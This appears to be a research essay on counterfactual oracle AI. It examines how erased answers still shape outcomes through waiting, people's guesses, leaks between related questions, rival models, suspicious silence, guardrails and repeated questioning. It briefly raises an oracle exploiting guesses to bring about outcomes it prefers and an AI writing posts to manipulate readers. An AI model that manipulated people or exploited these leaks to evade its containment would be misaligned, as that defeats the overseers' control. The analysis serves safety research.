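Bastardi and Shafir's results also point to a difference between erased and published answers. People tend to give information more weight when they have waited for it than when they knew it from the start. The effect can go either way. In a mortgage scenario, only 29% of people approved an applicant who they knew had an unpaid debt of $5,000. When the debt might have been $25,000 and they could wait to find out, 56% approved. Princeton University describes a similar result from Shafir's work with dialysis nurses, in which 65% were willing to give a kidney to a relative if they had first chosen to be tested for compatibility, compared with 44% if they knew from the start that they were suitable. An oracle's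 answer could therefore influence people more if they have waited for it than if they come across it unexpectedly. An oracle that learns only from erased episodes never observes this effect, because the answer does not arrive in those episodes.

### Share prices before Federal Reserve decisions

Financial markets regularly wait for announcements from the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates. The FOMC holds eight scheduled meetings a year and publishes the dates in advance, so investors learn nothing about the economy from the fact that a meeting is taking place. In the same way, depositors learn nothing from a question that the supervisor asks about every bank on the first of the month. The scheduled meetings are therefore useful for separating the effects of waiting from those of signalling.

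Lucca and Moench (2011), in *The Pre-FOMC Announcement Drift*, studied 131 of these meetings between September 1994 and March 2011. In the 24 hours before the announcement, which usually came at 2:15 pm, the S&P 500 index of US shares gained 0.49% on average beyond the return on Treasury bills. These 24-hour periods, eight a year, accounted for about 80% of what shares earned above Treasury bills over those years. From just before the announcement to the end of the day, the average return was about zero. The pattern was weaker between 1980 and 1993, at about 0.2%, and absent in the two decades before.

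Investors also traded less than usual in the hours before the announcement, and prices were less volatile. Both trading and volatility jumped when the decision came out. We would expect this if investors were postponing trades until they knew the decision. It is more direct evidence of waiting than the rise in prices, because when buyers and sellers both hold off, trading falls but prices have no obvious reason to go up.

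Economists have proposed several explanations for the rise:

- **Compensation for risk.** Investors may demand a higher return for holding shares when important news is due. But then they should earn it when the news arrives, and Lucca and Moench found that they earned it beforehand.
- **A change in who holds the risk.** Some investors may sell before the announcement, so that the others have to carry more risk and want to be paid for it. Lucca and Moench doubt this, because an investor who is afraid of trading against better-informed people can simply not trade.
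- **Good news.** The Federal Reserve may have been kinder to shareholders than they expected, many times in a row. It is unclear why prices would reflect this before the announcement, since officials avoid discussing policy in the week before a meeting.
- **Attention.** Investors may think hard about monetary policy only when a decision is close. Liberty Street Economics (2018), where Lucca and Moench updated their results, raises this possibility but notes that it does not explain why sophisticated investors leave the profit for others.

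Lucca and Moench found no relation between the rise before an announcement and how surprising the announcement was, so correct guesses about the decision do not seem to explain the rise.

The pattern has not lasted in its original form. From April 2011 the head of the Federal Reserve gave a press conference after about every other meeting, and Lucca and Moench's update found that prices then rose only before those meetings, by about 0.4%. In *The Disappearing Pre-FOMC Announcement Drift*, Kurov, Wolfe and Gilbert (2020) found that this rise also shrank. It averaged 0.44% for the twenty press-conference meetings up to the end of 2015 and 0.09% for the twenty from 2016 to 2019, which was hard to distinguish from ordinary days. They link the decline to lower market uncertainty, though forty meetings is a small sample.

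More recent papers disagree about whether the rise is payment for risk. Knox and Vissing-Jorgensen (2026), in *The Effect of the Federal Reserve on the Stock Market*, find an average rise of about 0.2% on the night before announcements between April 2011 and December 2023, but it reversed soon after the announcement. They also estimate from option prices that investors demand only 0.01% to 0.02% in extra return for holding shares through an announcement, which suggests that most of the original 0.49% was good news and not payment for risk. Pan and Peng (2023), in *The Pre-FOMC Drift in Long-Term Treasury Bonds*, favor payment for risk. In a version revised in June 2026, with data to the end of 2025, they report that long-term government bonds also gain on the day before an announcement, which Lucca and Moench had not found.

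The 0.49% rise is not a reliable estimate of the typical effect of a pending answer, because Lucca and Moench found no similar rise before nine other regular US economic releases, including employment and inflation figures, or before the decisions of European, British and Japanese central banks. The Federal Reserve also sets interest rates instead of only predicting them, so investors are waiting for an action as well as information. The research does show that markets can behave differently before an announcement that everybody expects, and that the difference can grow, shrink or disappear within a few years. An estimate of the correction for waiting could therefore be wrong a decade later.

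### Forecasting the best posts on a forum

Waiting does the most damage when the oracle has to predict the work of the people who are waiting. Wei Dai proposed such a use in 2019, in a competition Armstrong announced in *Contest* for safe and useful questions to ask an oracle. A counterfactual oracle would predict the best posts from some future period on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment. If the draw erased the prediction, an automated system would later compare it with the posts that readers had voted highest, and reward the oracle for similarity. If the prediction was not erased, researchers could read their own future work early. Wei Dai thought this could greatly speed up research and would be safe, since people would see only posts like those they would have written anyway.

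But researchers who know about the request may not write those posts. Suppose the forum announces on 1 March that it has asked the oracle for the best posts of March, and that the reply is due on 8 March. A post takes thirty days of work. A researcher who starts at once finishes in time for the post to be part of what the oracle predicts. One who waits for the reply, only to find that the draw has erased it, starts a week late and can't finish the post in March.

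Waiting loses seven days of work, but saves thirty if the reply contains a usable version of the post, presumably because somebody else would have written one. Let p be the probability that an unerased reply contains a usable version. Waiting is worthwhile if 0.99 × 30 × p is more than 7, so p has to be above about 24%.

However, p depends on how many researchers wait. If they all wait, nobody finishes a post in the erased March, so the oracle has nothing good to predict and waiting is pointless. If nobody waits, the reply is full of useful posts, and everybody would have done better to wait. The forum should settle in between, where waiting and starting are equally attractive and p is 24%. Suppose that p would be 60% if nobody waited, and that it falls in proportion to the share of researchers who wait. Then about 61% of them wait. If a better oracle raises the 60% to 90%, about 74% wait,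 and p is still 24%. In this simple model, the whole improvement is lost because more researchers wait and the oracle has less to predict.

The time lost by waiting matters just as much. If researchers can fill the week with other useful work and lose only one day by waiting, about 94% wait for the original oracle and p falls to roughly 3%. Real researchers would be less calculating, and some would write the post anyway because they enjoy it or want the credit. But in the model, the prediction gets worse even if only some of them hold back.

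A commenter on the proposal had a different worry, that another AI might write some of the future posts to manipulate readers. Wei Dai suggested that the oracle could instead predict a more secure forum, such as one inside a single research team. That would help against manipulation but probably make the waiting worse, because everyone in a small team would know about the request and could easily agree to wait for the answer, whereas many people who write for a public forum might never hear about it.

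Wei Dai later generalised the idea to predicting any future publication, including newspapers. Waiting should matter much less for newspapers, because they cannot delay reporting an earthquake for a week to see whether an oracle has already written the report. The earthquake also happens whether or not the reporters wait.

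## How guesses about the answer do the work of the answer

An investor who expects an oracle to forecast high profits for a company can buy its shares before the forecast comes out. If the draw then erases the forecast, the investor has still done what someone who read it would have done. So an erased answer can still influence events if enough people guess it correctly and act on their guesses.

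The toy economy of 26 companies leaves out guesses about the answer, but adding them takes only one more term. The extended model is an illustration that Armstrong and O'Rourke did not propose, and nobody has measured how strongly people act on such guesses.

### Guesses in the toy economy

In the original economy, publishing a forecast o changes a company's profit from its undisturbed level f to 0.7f + 0.6o, a difference of 0.6o − 0.3f. Suppose that people who cannot read the forecast guess that it is b, and respond to the guess in the same way but less strongly. Under erasure, the company then earns

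profit = f + λ(0.6b − 0.3f)

where λ is the weight people give a guess compared with a published answer. If λ is 0, nobody acts on guesses and the original economy returns. If λ is 1, people trust their guess as much as they would trust the forecast itself. A λ of 0.5 could mean that everybody responds half as strongly, or that half of them respond fully and the rest ignore the matter.

Suppose λ = 0.5 and people guess that the forecast for the company due to earn 6 is 6. The company then earns 6 + 0.5 × (3.6 − 1.8) = 6.9 in erased episodes. The oracle learns from those episodes, so it comes to answer 6.9. That answer is correct for erased episodes, but it is 0.9 more than the company would earn without the influence of people's guesses. The independence equation still holds, because the guess depends on what people know about the oracle, not on the particular answer.

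People who guess 6 when the oracle answers 6.9 are making a mistake that they can correct, since they get to read most of its answers. Suppose they become good enough that their guess always matches the answer. The guess, the answer and the erased profit are then all the same number, and solving for it gives the self-consistent answer:

b = f(1 − 0.3λ) / (1 − 0.6λ)

For the company due to earn 6, the results are:

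| Weight of a guess (λ) | Erased profit if people guess 6 | Self-consistent answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 6.45 | 6.53 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 7.29 |
| 0.75 | 7.35 | 8.45 |
| 1 | 7.8 | 10.5 |

The last figure, 10.5, is also the self-consistent forecast for this company when the oracle publishes every answer. So if people guess perfectly and trust their guesses completely, erasing the answer has no effect. With λ = 0.5, the answer moves from 6 to 7.29, less than a third of the way to 10.5.

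Individual guesses can be poor as long as they are right on average. If half the investors guess 5.29 and the other half guess 9.29, the average guess and the profit are both still 7.29. But a shared error does not cancel out. If everyone always guesses 1 too high, the self-consistent answer at λ = 0.5 rises to 7.71.

Guessing also makes the oracle's track record misleading. When people read the forecast, an oracle that answers 6 is 1.8 too low, one that answers 7.29 is 1.29 too low, and one that answers 10.5 is exactly right. As people get better at guessing, the oracle's published forecasts become more accurate, but users learn less from them about how the company would do if left alone. Someone who judged the oracle by its published record would conclude that it had improved.

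Assuming a large λ is not always reasonable. An investor who calculates that the company will earn 6, and concludes that the oracle must have forecast 6, has learned nothing about the company and has no new reason to buy. For guesses like this, λ should be close to zero. It should be larger when a guess carries information that people did not already have, for example from an answer the oracle published last month. It should also be larger when people care what others will do, because an investor or depositor may then act on what they expect others to guess.

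### Retraining on erased cases

People can arrive at accurate guesses by remembering the last answer they read. Suppose λ = 0.5 and the oracle first answers 6, which it learned before anybody had heard of it. People read this answer in an ordinary episode, and when the draw next erases an answer, they guess 6. The company earns 6.9. The oracle retrains on the erased cases and answers 6.9, and people read that and guess it the next time. Successive answers are 6, 6.9, 7.17 and 7.25, approaching 7.29. With λ = 1, they are 6, 7.8, 8.88 and 9.53, approaching 10.5.

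All the training data in this sequence come from erased episodes, as the design requires. The published answers still affect the data because people remember them and act on them during those episodes.

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of predictors that are repeatedly retrained on a world their own predictions have changed. They call a predictor performatively stable if it is the best predictor for the world that results from using it, so retraining would not change it. They proved that repeated retraining leads to a single stable predictor if the scoring function is well behaved and the world responds weakly enough. For squared error, weakly enough means that changing the predictions by 1 changes the outcomes by less than 1. In the guess model, changing the last answer by 1 changes the next erased profit by 0.6λ, which is never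 more than 0.6, so retraining always converges.

Retraining can fail to settle if the response is stronger or comes in jumps. In one example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½, and 1 otherwise. No prediction is stable, and retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Much the same could happen under erasure. Suppose a weak bank fails with probability 90% if left alone and 5% if its owners add capital, which they do whenever they guess that the oracle's figure is 50% or higher. After the oracle has published 90%, the owners expect the same figure again and add capital, so the erased cases show a failure rate of 5%. The oracle retrains and publishes 5%, the owners stop adding capital, and the rate returns to 90%.

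People often act on thresholds like this. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, give the example of doctors who treat any patient whose predicted risk is above a fixed level, and they describe the assumption of weak, smooth influence as plainly false in practice. They instead propose a predictor that chooses at random among several models. They proved that some such mixture is always stable, meaning that no single model would have predicted the mixture's outcomes better on average. They also found a way to reach a stable mixture after trying relatively few models. For the bank with attentive owners, one solution is an oracle that answers 50% on about 47% of occasions and slightly below 50% on the others. The bank then fails half the time, as forecast. But a supervisor who reads "50%" doesn't learn that the bank would fail with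 probability 90% if left alone, or that new capital would reduce this to 5%.

These results are encouraging for a developer who wants forecasts that stay correct after people respond to them. But they also show how retraining can undermine a counterfactual oracle by bringing people's responses back into answers that should exclude them.

Past the threshold, even finding a stable answer can be impractical. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that once the response is slightly stronger than one for one, finding a stable predictor is in general as hard as finding an equilibrium in an arbitrary game, a problem with no known efficient solution. This is true even if the score is squared error and outcomes shift in proportion to the predictions. They also proved that any method can need exponentially many rounds of retraining.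 These results don't affect a forecast for a single company, where one line of algebra gives the answer, but they could matter for an oracle that answers thousands of linked questions about an economy.

### Two self-consistent answers for one bank

Each company in the toy economy has only one self-consistent answer for a given λ, so guesses can make the oracle's answer less useful but cannot move the economy from a good state to a bad one. The supervisor's bank, where depositors run once the published figure reaches 30%, is more fragile. If depositors can't read the figure but apply the same limit to their guess about it, they run once their guess reaches 30%.

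If depositors guess that the oracle will answer 2%, they stay calm, the bank fails in 2% of erased episodes, and the oracle learns to answer 2%. If they guess 99%, they run, the bank fails in 99% of erased episodes, and the oracle learns to answer 99%. Either guess turns out to be right, even though nobody reads an answer in any of these episodes.

The scoring rule therefore no longer always favors the harmless answer. If depositors guess 99%, the oracle's penalty is 0.0099 for answering 99% and about 0.95 for answering 2%. An oracle that is scored only on erased answers, and takes depositors' behaviour as given, will then forecast the bank's ruin. Whether an oracle would also exploit such guesses to bring about the outcome it prefers is a separate question.

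The first guess decides which answer retraining reaches. Any guess below 30% leads to 2%, and any guess of 30% or more leads to 99%. A mistaken figure of 40% published last month about a sound bank would be enough to start a run the next time the draw erased an answer about that bank. News that the question had been asked would also be enough, if depositors took it as a sign of trouble and assumed that the oracle agreed.

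Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, explains a standard model in which bank depositors respond to forecasts of what other depositors will do. A hundred depositors each put $1 into a bank, which invests the money in assets worth $1 each if sold early and $2 each if held to the end. The bank promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early. Twenty-five depositors need their money early. If only those 25 withdraw early, the other 75 receive $1.81 each at the end, so waiting is sensible. If everybody tries to withdraw early, the bank runs out of money after paying 78 of them, so nobody wants to be late. Either forecast, that a quarter will withdraw early or that all will, comes true if depositors believe it.

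Waiting stops being worthwhile when a depositor expects more than 56.25% of the others to withdraw. Suppose some of the 75 patient depositors guess that the oracle has forecast failure, and withdraw. If 31 do, there are 56 withdrawals in all, and those who stay still receive slightly more than $1.28. If 32 do, those who stay receive less than $1.28, so anyone who expects this should withdraw too. Fewer than half of the patient depositors, acting on a guess that may be wrong, can therefore make a run sensible for the rest.

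Diamond points out that a bank in the good state stays there unless beliefs change a great deal, which requires something that nearly all depositors see and believe others see. A newspaper story can change beliefs that much even if many readers know it is inaccurate. A publicised consultation of a respected oracle also seems well suited to this if most people would guess the same answer. If half the depositors would guess "safe" and the other half have no idea, the consultation is probably harmless.

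In a similar example from Heitzig, announcing that a startup has a 10% or 90% chance of success makes the figure come true, while announcing 80% does so only precariously. If 80% is a tipping point like the bank's 30%, slightly lower guesses lead down to 10% and slightly higher ones lead up to 90%. Heitzig's proposed oracle would always start from the no-information baseline, so a fixed rule would determine where it ends up. Under erasure, the starting point is whatever people happen to guess first, which no rule controls.

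### Where guesses come from

Past answers are the easiest source, since a bank's chance of failing usually changes little from one month to the next.

Answers to related questions can reveal an erased answer exactly. Suppose a region has four banks, and the draw erases the oracle's answer about one of them. The oracle has also published a 2% chance of failure for each of the other three, and has forecast that 1.05 of the four will fail on average. The other three account for 0.06 of that, which leaves 0.99, so the erased answer was 99%. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, by Hudson and Treutlein (2023), describes the general problem that information about hidden predictions can leak through logical connections between questions, including repeated and rephrased versions of the same question. The oracle then trains on a world that its hidden predictions have influenced.

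A partial remedy is to put related questions under a single draw. Armstrong and O'Rourke let an oracle answer several questions in one episode. If the draw erases the answers, the reward is the sum of their scores; otherwise it is zero. In the example of the four banks, all five answers would then disappear together. But the supervisor would have to recognize in advance which questions are related, and the previous month's answers would still be public.

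People can also reason from what they know about the oracle. An accurate oracle's answer is easier to guess in one respect, because it is close to the truth, which other competent analysts are also trying to estimate. If the oracle is a model that anybody can use, guessing takes no skill, since a depositor can put the same question to another copy of the model and get almost the same answer. Erasing the answer the supervisor received then keeps very little secret.

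If the oracle is private, the depositor can ask a different AI model instead. The more similar different models' answers are, the better this model's answer predicts the oracle's.

### How often different models agree

Two good models will often agree because both are right. Someone guessing an oracle's answer also needs to match its mistakes, so it is more informative to measure how often models make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of over 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On another, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer agreed more than others did. More accurate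 models also shared more of their mistakes, even after allowing for a common developer or design. If this pattern continues, better oracles will be easier to guess with the help of rival models.

Agreement can be higher still in a specialised field. On questions about Colombian law, models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Shared mistakes make consulting several models less useful for finding out the law, but they also make it easier to guess what another model would answer.

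Forecasting questions, unlike exam questions, have no answer to look up. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, which Spiro compares with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to a single oracle with some noise.

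That conclusion seems too strong. An error here is the forecast minus the outcome, and models that answer the same question share its outcome, which alone makes their errors similar. For example, two forecasters who gave 40% and 60% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, although their forecasts were always 20 points apart. Subtracting one error from the other cancels the outcome and leaves the difference between the forecasts, so Spiro's figures for the size, bias and correlation of the errors imply how far apart the forecasts were. The typical gap (the root mean square) is about 25 percentage points between GPT-4o and Claude, and almost 30 for the other two pairs. A depositor who used one of these models to guess another's answer about the bank could easily guess below 30% when the answer was above it, or the reverse.

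Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested four Claude and two Qwen models on 3,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket. The average correlation between the models' squared errors was 0.42 for events up to the end of 2024 and 0.62 for events from mid-2025 onwards, most of which were too recent for the models to have learned the result in training. Most of the rise came from the Claude models, which gave similarly cautious forecasts when they could not remember what had happened. Squared errors depend partly on the outcome, which is the same for every model, so 0.62 overstates how similar the forecasts were. But the increase suggests that agreement on exam questions, or on events that models may remember, is an imperfect guide to agreement about the future.

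*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of shared outcomes by comparing forecasts directly. On 113 Metaculus questions, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave probabilities close to those of Gemini 3 Pro. Grok 4 and a model the researchers had trained for forecasting differed more. The researchers then looked for the best combination of five forecasts. Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the combination's score by less than 0.1 points, on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100, because the other could largely replace it. Excluding Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points. All the models worked from research gathered in advance by the same kind of pipeline, which probably made their forecasts more alike than those of rival firms would be.

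A rival model is a good source of guesses about an oracle that resembles the mainstream models, but a poor one about an oracle with unusual training or private data. A banking supervisor's oracle, for example, would presumably have confidential data about the bank, which no public model has.

There is much less evidence on whether people act on such guesses. Spiro looked at 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, to see whether human forecasters had moved towards the models' forecasts. Spiro estimated that, apart from their movement towards the truth, they had closed about 2% of the gap (margin of error −3% to 7%). This is at most weak evidence that λ is small, because the forecasters were much more accurate than the models and had little reason to copy them. The comparison also ended within months of ChatGPT's release, before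 the three models in the study existed.

### Oracles that forecast in parallel

If another oracle has published an answer to the same question, people hardly need to guess. Hudson and Treutlein imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. OpenAI's oracle predicts prices in a world where people read DeepMind's forecast but not OpenAI's, and DeepMind's oracle does the reverse. Each therefore predicts how the market will respond to the other's forecast. If DeepMind's forecast would not come true once people read it, OpenAI's oracle forecasts what would happen instead, DeepMind's oracle takes that into account, and so on. The process can settle only at a self-consistent forecast, which is what erasure was meant to prevent.

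In the toy economy, this can defeat the design almost completely. Suppose two firms forecast the profit of the company due to earn 6, and each independently erases a random 1% of its forecasts. When the first firm's forecast is erased, people can still read the second firm's 99% of the time. If one forecast affects them as much as two, the second firm's forecast affects the first oracle's training data exactly as a guess with λ = 0.99 would. Both oracles end up answering 10.39, compared with 10.5 if neither firm erased anything. Even if each firm erased half of its forecasts, they would answer 7.29.

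One draw for both firms would solve this particular problem. Both forecasts would disappear together, and the oracles would answer 6 again, provided nobody acted on guesses. But competitors would have to tell each other what they were asking and agree to lose their answers at the same time. They would also have to include everyone else with a capable oracle. Other oracles that people consult only after an erasure raise a similar problem.

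Hudson and Treutlein also consider the case where each oracle predicts a world in which it does not exist. A single oracle would answer 6. With two, each predicts a world with one oracle, which publishes 6, so each answers 7.8. With three, the answer is 8.88, and with ten it is 10.45. In general, n oracles take the process n steps along, stopping early if they reach a self-consistent forecast. Removing one oracle from the imagined world therefore makes less difference the more oracles there are.

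More oracles can also make the process unstable. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, proved that several predictors of the same outcome can go from stability to instability, and even chaos, if they update too aggressively. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, give a condition for stability that depends on who influences whom. They build a matrix of how strongly each predictor influences every other and calculate its spectral radius, which measures how much the whole network amplifies a disturbance in the long run. If the radius is below 1, repeated retraining always leads to a single stable set of predictions. Above 1, this is not guaranteed, and in some systems every predictor that relies on its own local information does badly.

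For the two firms, the spectral radius is about 0.6, so their forecasts settle. The effect of adding a third firm depends on how investors use the forecasts. If each forecast adds its own effect to profits, the spectral radius doubles to about 1.2. If we ignore the rare double erasures, the three oracles' forecasts for the company due to earn 6 would then rise from 6 to 9.6, 13.9 and 19.1, and keep climbing. But if investors divide their attention among the three forecasts, or average them, the total influence is the same as before and the forecasts settle near 10.5.

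## What people do when no answer arrives

When the draw erases the oracle's answer about the bank, the supervisor and the depositors learn at once that they will not get to read it. This is called visible erasure. People may then draw conclusions from the missing answer, ask again, or carry out a plan they made for this case. A well-trained counterfactual oracle predicts these reactions too.

### What people infer from silence

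If a random draw decides which answers to erase, and everybody knows this, the silence is uninformative. Forecasts of failure and forecasts of survival are equally likely to be erased, so a depositor who put the bank's chance of failure at 2% should keep that estimate.

This changes if depositors suspect the supervisor of using the draw as an excuse. Suppose the oracle has confidential data that show which banks will fail. The draw erases a share ε of its answers, and depositors think there is a probability s that the supervisor would suppress a forecast of failure and blame the draw. The ratio in Bayes' rule is then

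P(silence | bank would fail) / P(silence | bank would survive) = (ε + (1 − ε)s) / ε

When ε is 1%, a 5% suspicion that the supervisor suppresses bad news raises the depositors' estimate from 2% to 11%, and a 20% suspicion raises it to 30%, which starts a run. When ε is 10%, a 20% suspicion raises it only to about 5%. Even depositors who were certain of suppression would raise their estimate only to 17%, because many sound banks would lose their answers too. When erasures are rare, users can read nearly every answer, but each missing answer is more suspicious.

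A draw held in public, like a televised lottery, would remove most of the suspicion. Another option is to publish erased answers once the outcome is settled. One entry in Armstrong's competition, *Contest*, would have done this with probabilities for world events. The entry was meant to let people calculate the score, but depositors could also check the published answers to see whether the erased forecasts had been gloomier than the rest. By then the answer can't affect the event it was about, although it helps people guess the next one.

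Silence is more informative when somebody chooses it. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that silence can then reveal almost everything. Suppose banks fall into five equal groups, with a 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% or 5% chance of failure, and each bank can choose whether to publish the oracle's figure for it. If all stayed silent, depositors would assume the average, 3%. The 1% and 2% banks look better than that if they publish, so they do. The average among the silent banks is now 4%, so the 3% banks publish too. That raises the average to 4.5%, and the 4% banks publish as well. Only the 5% banks gain nothing by publishing, so depositors can infer that any bank still silent has a 5% chance of failure.

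The argument requires that publishing is free, that a bank cannot fake its figure, and that depositors know the bank has a figure to publish. Random erasure weakens the last condition, because a silent bank may have no answer. At an erasure rate of 1%, erasure is an unlikely reason for silence, and depositors would still estimate a silent bank's figure at 4.9%. Banks with a figure of 4% can also hide by staying silent only if the draw erases more than a sixth of all answers.

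People are less suspicious in practice than the argument assumes. Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this with a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a secret number, chose whether to reveal it, and earned more if the other player guessed high. Players with low numbers often stayed silent, and the other players then guessed too high. Guesses improved when players received feedback over repeated rounds. Depositors might therefore take the first unexplained silence calmly and react more strongly once they have seen what happens to banks without a forecast.

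### When a guardrail withholds the answer

In these cases a person suppresses the answer, but software can do it too. The predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose works behind a guardrail, a check that compares two predictions before it releases an answer. One is the probability of some harmful event H if the system releases its figure q. The other is the probability of H if the system returns the symbol "noprediction" instead. The difference is

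Δ = logit P(H | release q) − logit P(H | withhold q)

where logit is the logarithm of the odds, and a negative difference counts as zero. If Δ reaches a threshold α, the system withholds the figure. With α at 0.69, for example, it withholds any answer whose release would at least double the odds of harm.

For the sound bank, a published failure probability of either 2% or 99% would prove accurate, and there is little need for the guardrail. The code around the predictor may choose between these self-consistent answers by an explicit rule. If the rule prefers the answer with less predicted harm, the code would choose 2%.

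Suppose a weaker bank has a 40% chance of failing if depositors stay calm and a 99% chance if they run, and they run if the published figure is 30% or more. A figure below 30% would be false, because depositors would stay calm and the risk would still be 40%. Any higher figure would cause a run, so the only self-consistent answer is 99%. Publishing it raises the odds of failure from 2:3 to 99:1, so Δ is about 5 and the guardrail withholds the answer.

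But if the supervisor asks about every bank and all the sound ones get a figure of 2%, depositors can work out what "noprediction" means. They raise their estimate to 40% and run on the weak bank. A good predictor takes this into account, so it forecasts 99% whether or not the system publishes the figure. That makes Δ zero, so the guardrail releases the 99% forecast. The guardrail protects the weak bank only until depositors learn how it works.

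Bengio and colleagues explicitly limit their guardrail to settings where people do nothing when the system withholds an answer, and they say that settings where silence is itself risky need a separate analysis. They also define a measure of risk for the whole system, which compares the guarded system with one that returns "noprediction" to every question. That comparison would reveal the damage, because if the system never answered anything, its silence about the weak bank would be uninformative and the bank would fail with probability 40%.

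Random erasures could partly hide the guardrail's deliberate silences. Suppose one bank in fifty is weak in this way, and a random draw also erases 1% of the answers about sound banks. A depositor who gets no answer then estimates a 27.5% chance of failure, just below the level that would start a run. If the draw erases 10%, the estimate falls to about 8%. But depositors at sound banks can't tell a random silence from a deliberate one, so they become more worried too. Adding a guardrail to a counterfactual oracle would therefore make its random erasures alarming, and the oracle would learn from episodes in which depositors were alarmed. Labelling the two kinds of silence would prevent this, but it would also reveal which banks are weak.

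### Asking again

A supervisor who wanted the answer enough to ask for it will probably still want it after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question. Call the two erasures E₁ and E₂. The first oracle learns to answer E(F | E₁), the expected outcome when nobody reads its own answer. The useful quantity is E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected outcome when nobody reads either answer. If the supervisor always turns to a second oracle after an erasure, and that oracle's answer disappears with probability ε, the two are related by

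E(F | E₁) = ε · E(F | E₁, E₂) + (1 − ε) · E(F | E₁, second answer read)

With ε at 1%, the first oracle's answer is 99% a forecast of a world where people have read the second oracle's answer.

In the toy economy, the company earns 6 when nobody sees a forecast and 4.2 plus 60% of the forecast when people see one. If users consult a second oracle only after the first answer is erased, and give up if the second is erased too, the second oracle answers 6. People read that answer 99% of the time, and the company then earns 7.8. The first oracle therefore answers 0.01 × 6 + 0.99 × 7.8 = 7.78. If users would try a third oracle, the first answers 8.86, and with a fourth it answers 9.51.

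Suppose users never give up, and keep putting the question to the same oracle until they get to read an answer o. Then every erased episode ends with somebody reading a forecast after all, and the oracle's answer has to satisfy

o = (1 − ε)(4.2 + 0.6o) + εo

The solution is 10.5 for any value of ε below 1, the same as without erasure, so persistent users cancel the erasure completely.

### Whether asking twice does any harm

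A less accurate answer is not obviously dangerous. For example, a student will pass an exam unless an oracle predicts failure, which would make the student lose heart and fail. If the student asks a second oracle after the first answer is erased, the second oracle predicts the world where both answers are erased, and answers "pass". The student reads this and passes. The first oracle predicts a mixture of two worlds, and the student passes in both, so it also answers "pass", and asking twice seems to have done no harm.

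The reasoning is correct for this student because the last oracle in the chain describes a world without any forecast, and its answer stays true when somebody reads it. A forecast about a bank may not stay true once people read it. Suppose a bank would fail with probability 20% if no forecast were published. Publishing a figure of 20% makes some depositors nervous and raises the probability to 35%, and publishing a figure of 30% or more causes a run.

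With one oracle and no second attempt, the oracle answers 20% and the bank fails 35% of the time. Suppose the supervisor instead consults a second oracle after each erasure, which happens in 1% of episodes. The second oracle answers 20%, people read it, and the bank fails 35% of the time. The first oracle learns from those episodes, so it answers 34.85%. In the other 99% of episodes, people read that answer and run on the bank, which then fails 99% of the time.

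If attempts are unlimited, there is no last oracle, so the reassuring argument cannot start. Both 2% and 99% would then be possible answers for the sound bank in earlier examples, just as if the supervisor had never adopted erasure.

Someone who asks up to twice, with an erasure rate of 1%, ends up without an answer one time in 10,000. They could get the same result by asking one oracle only once, with an erasure rate of one in 10,000. The oracle would have far fewer episodes to learn from, but none of them would include a second answer.

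### Ways to stop people asking again

In the discussion under Armstrong's post *Oracle paper*, a reader suggested that the oracle could assume people will ignore all its future answers as well as the present one. Then nobody would need to stop users from asking again. Armstrong replied that if users ask n times, the oracle would be describing an event of probability εⁿ, in which the user would probably be very frustrated. If each erasure has a 1% chance, three in a row happen once in a million times. A supervisor who sees that might reasonably suspect sabotage and close the bank as a precaution, and the oracle would have to include this in its forecast. Armstrong preferred to lower ε and not allow further questions.

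Using one shared draw for every answer about the same bank for the rest of the month would avoid the tiny probability. Armstrong's model entry in *Contest* uses a rule to similar effect. It asks for a company's share price in a month and assumes that if the programmers don't see the answer, they won't ask this or any other oracle again during that month. But people may reword the question, as Hudson and Treutlein expect in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*.

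Two participants in the competition discussed "erasure insurance", which would pay clients when an answer is erased. They wanted it to help fund a halt in the use of oracles after an erasure. The premium is small if erasures are rare. The company with the uncertain project expected to earn 60 with a perfect forecast and 28 without one, so an erasure costs it 32, and a fair premium at an erasure rate of 1% is 0.32. But a client who has been paid the 32 can gain another 32 by asking a different oracle. The insurance discourages this only if the insurer can detect clients who ask again and withholds their payment.

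### Chains of newly built oracles

People who have no oracle to ask may build one. Hudson and Treutlein describe this problem for an oracle that predicts a world without itself. If a question is important, people probably want an oracle's opinion badly, so the first oracle predicts that in a world without it they will build another and ask that one. The new oracle also predicts a world without itself, where people build another, and so on. The answers pass back down the chain until they reach a self-consistent forecast, which the original oracle then gives.

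The size of this effect depends on how much time people have to build new oracles, which Hudson and Treutlein leave out. If building an oracle takes six months, nobody can build one in time to answer a question about the next thirty days. But suppose the question is about the toy company's profit in two years. In the imagined worlds, people could finish new oracles after 6, 12 and 18 months, while one finished after 24 months would come too late. If a forecast has its full effect however late it comes, the original oracle answers 9.53 instead of 6, the same as if four such oracles had existed from the start.

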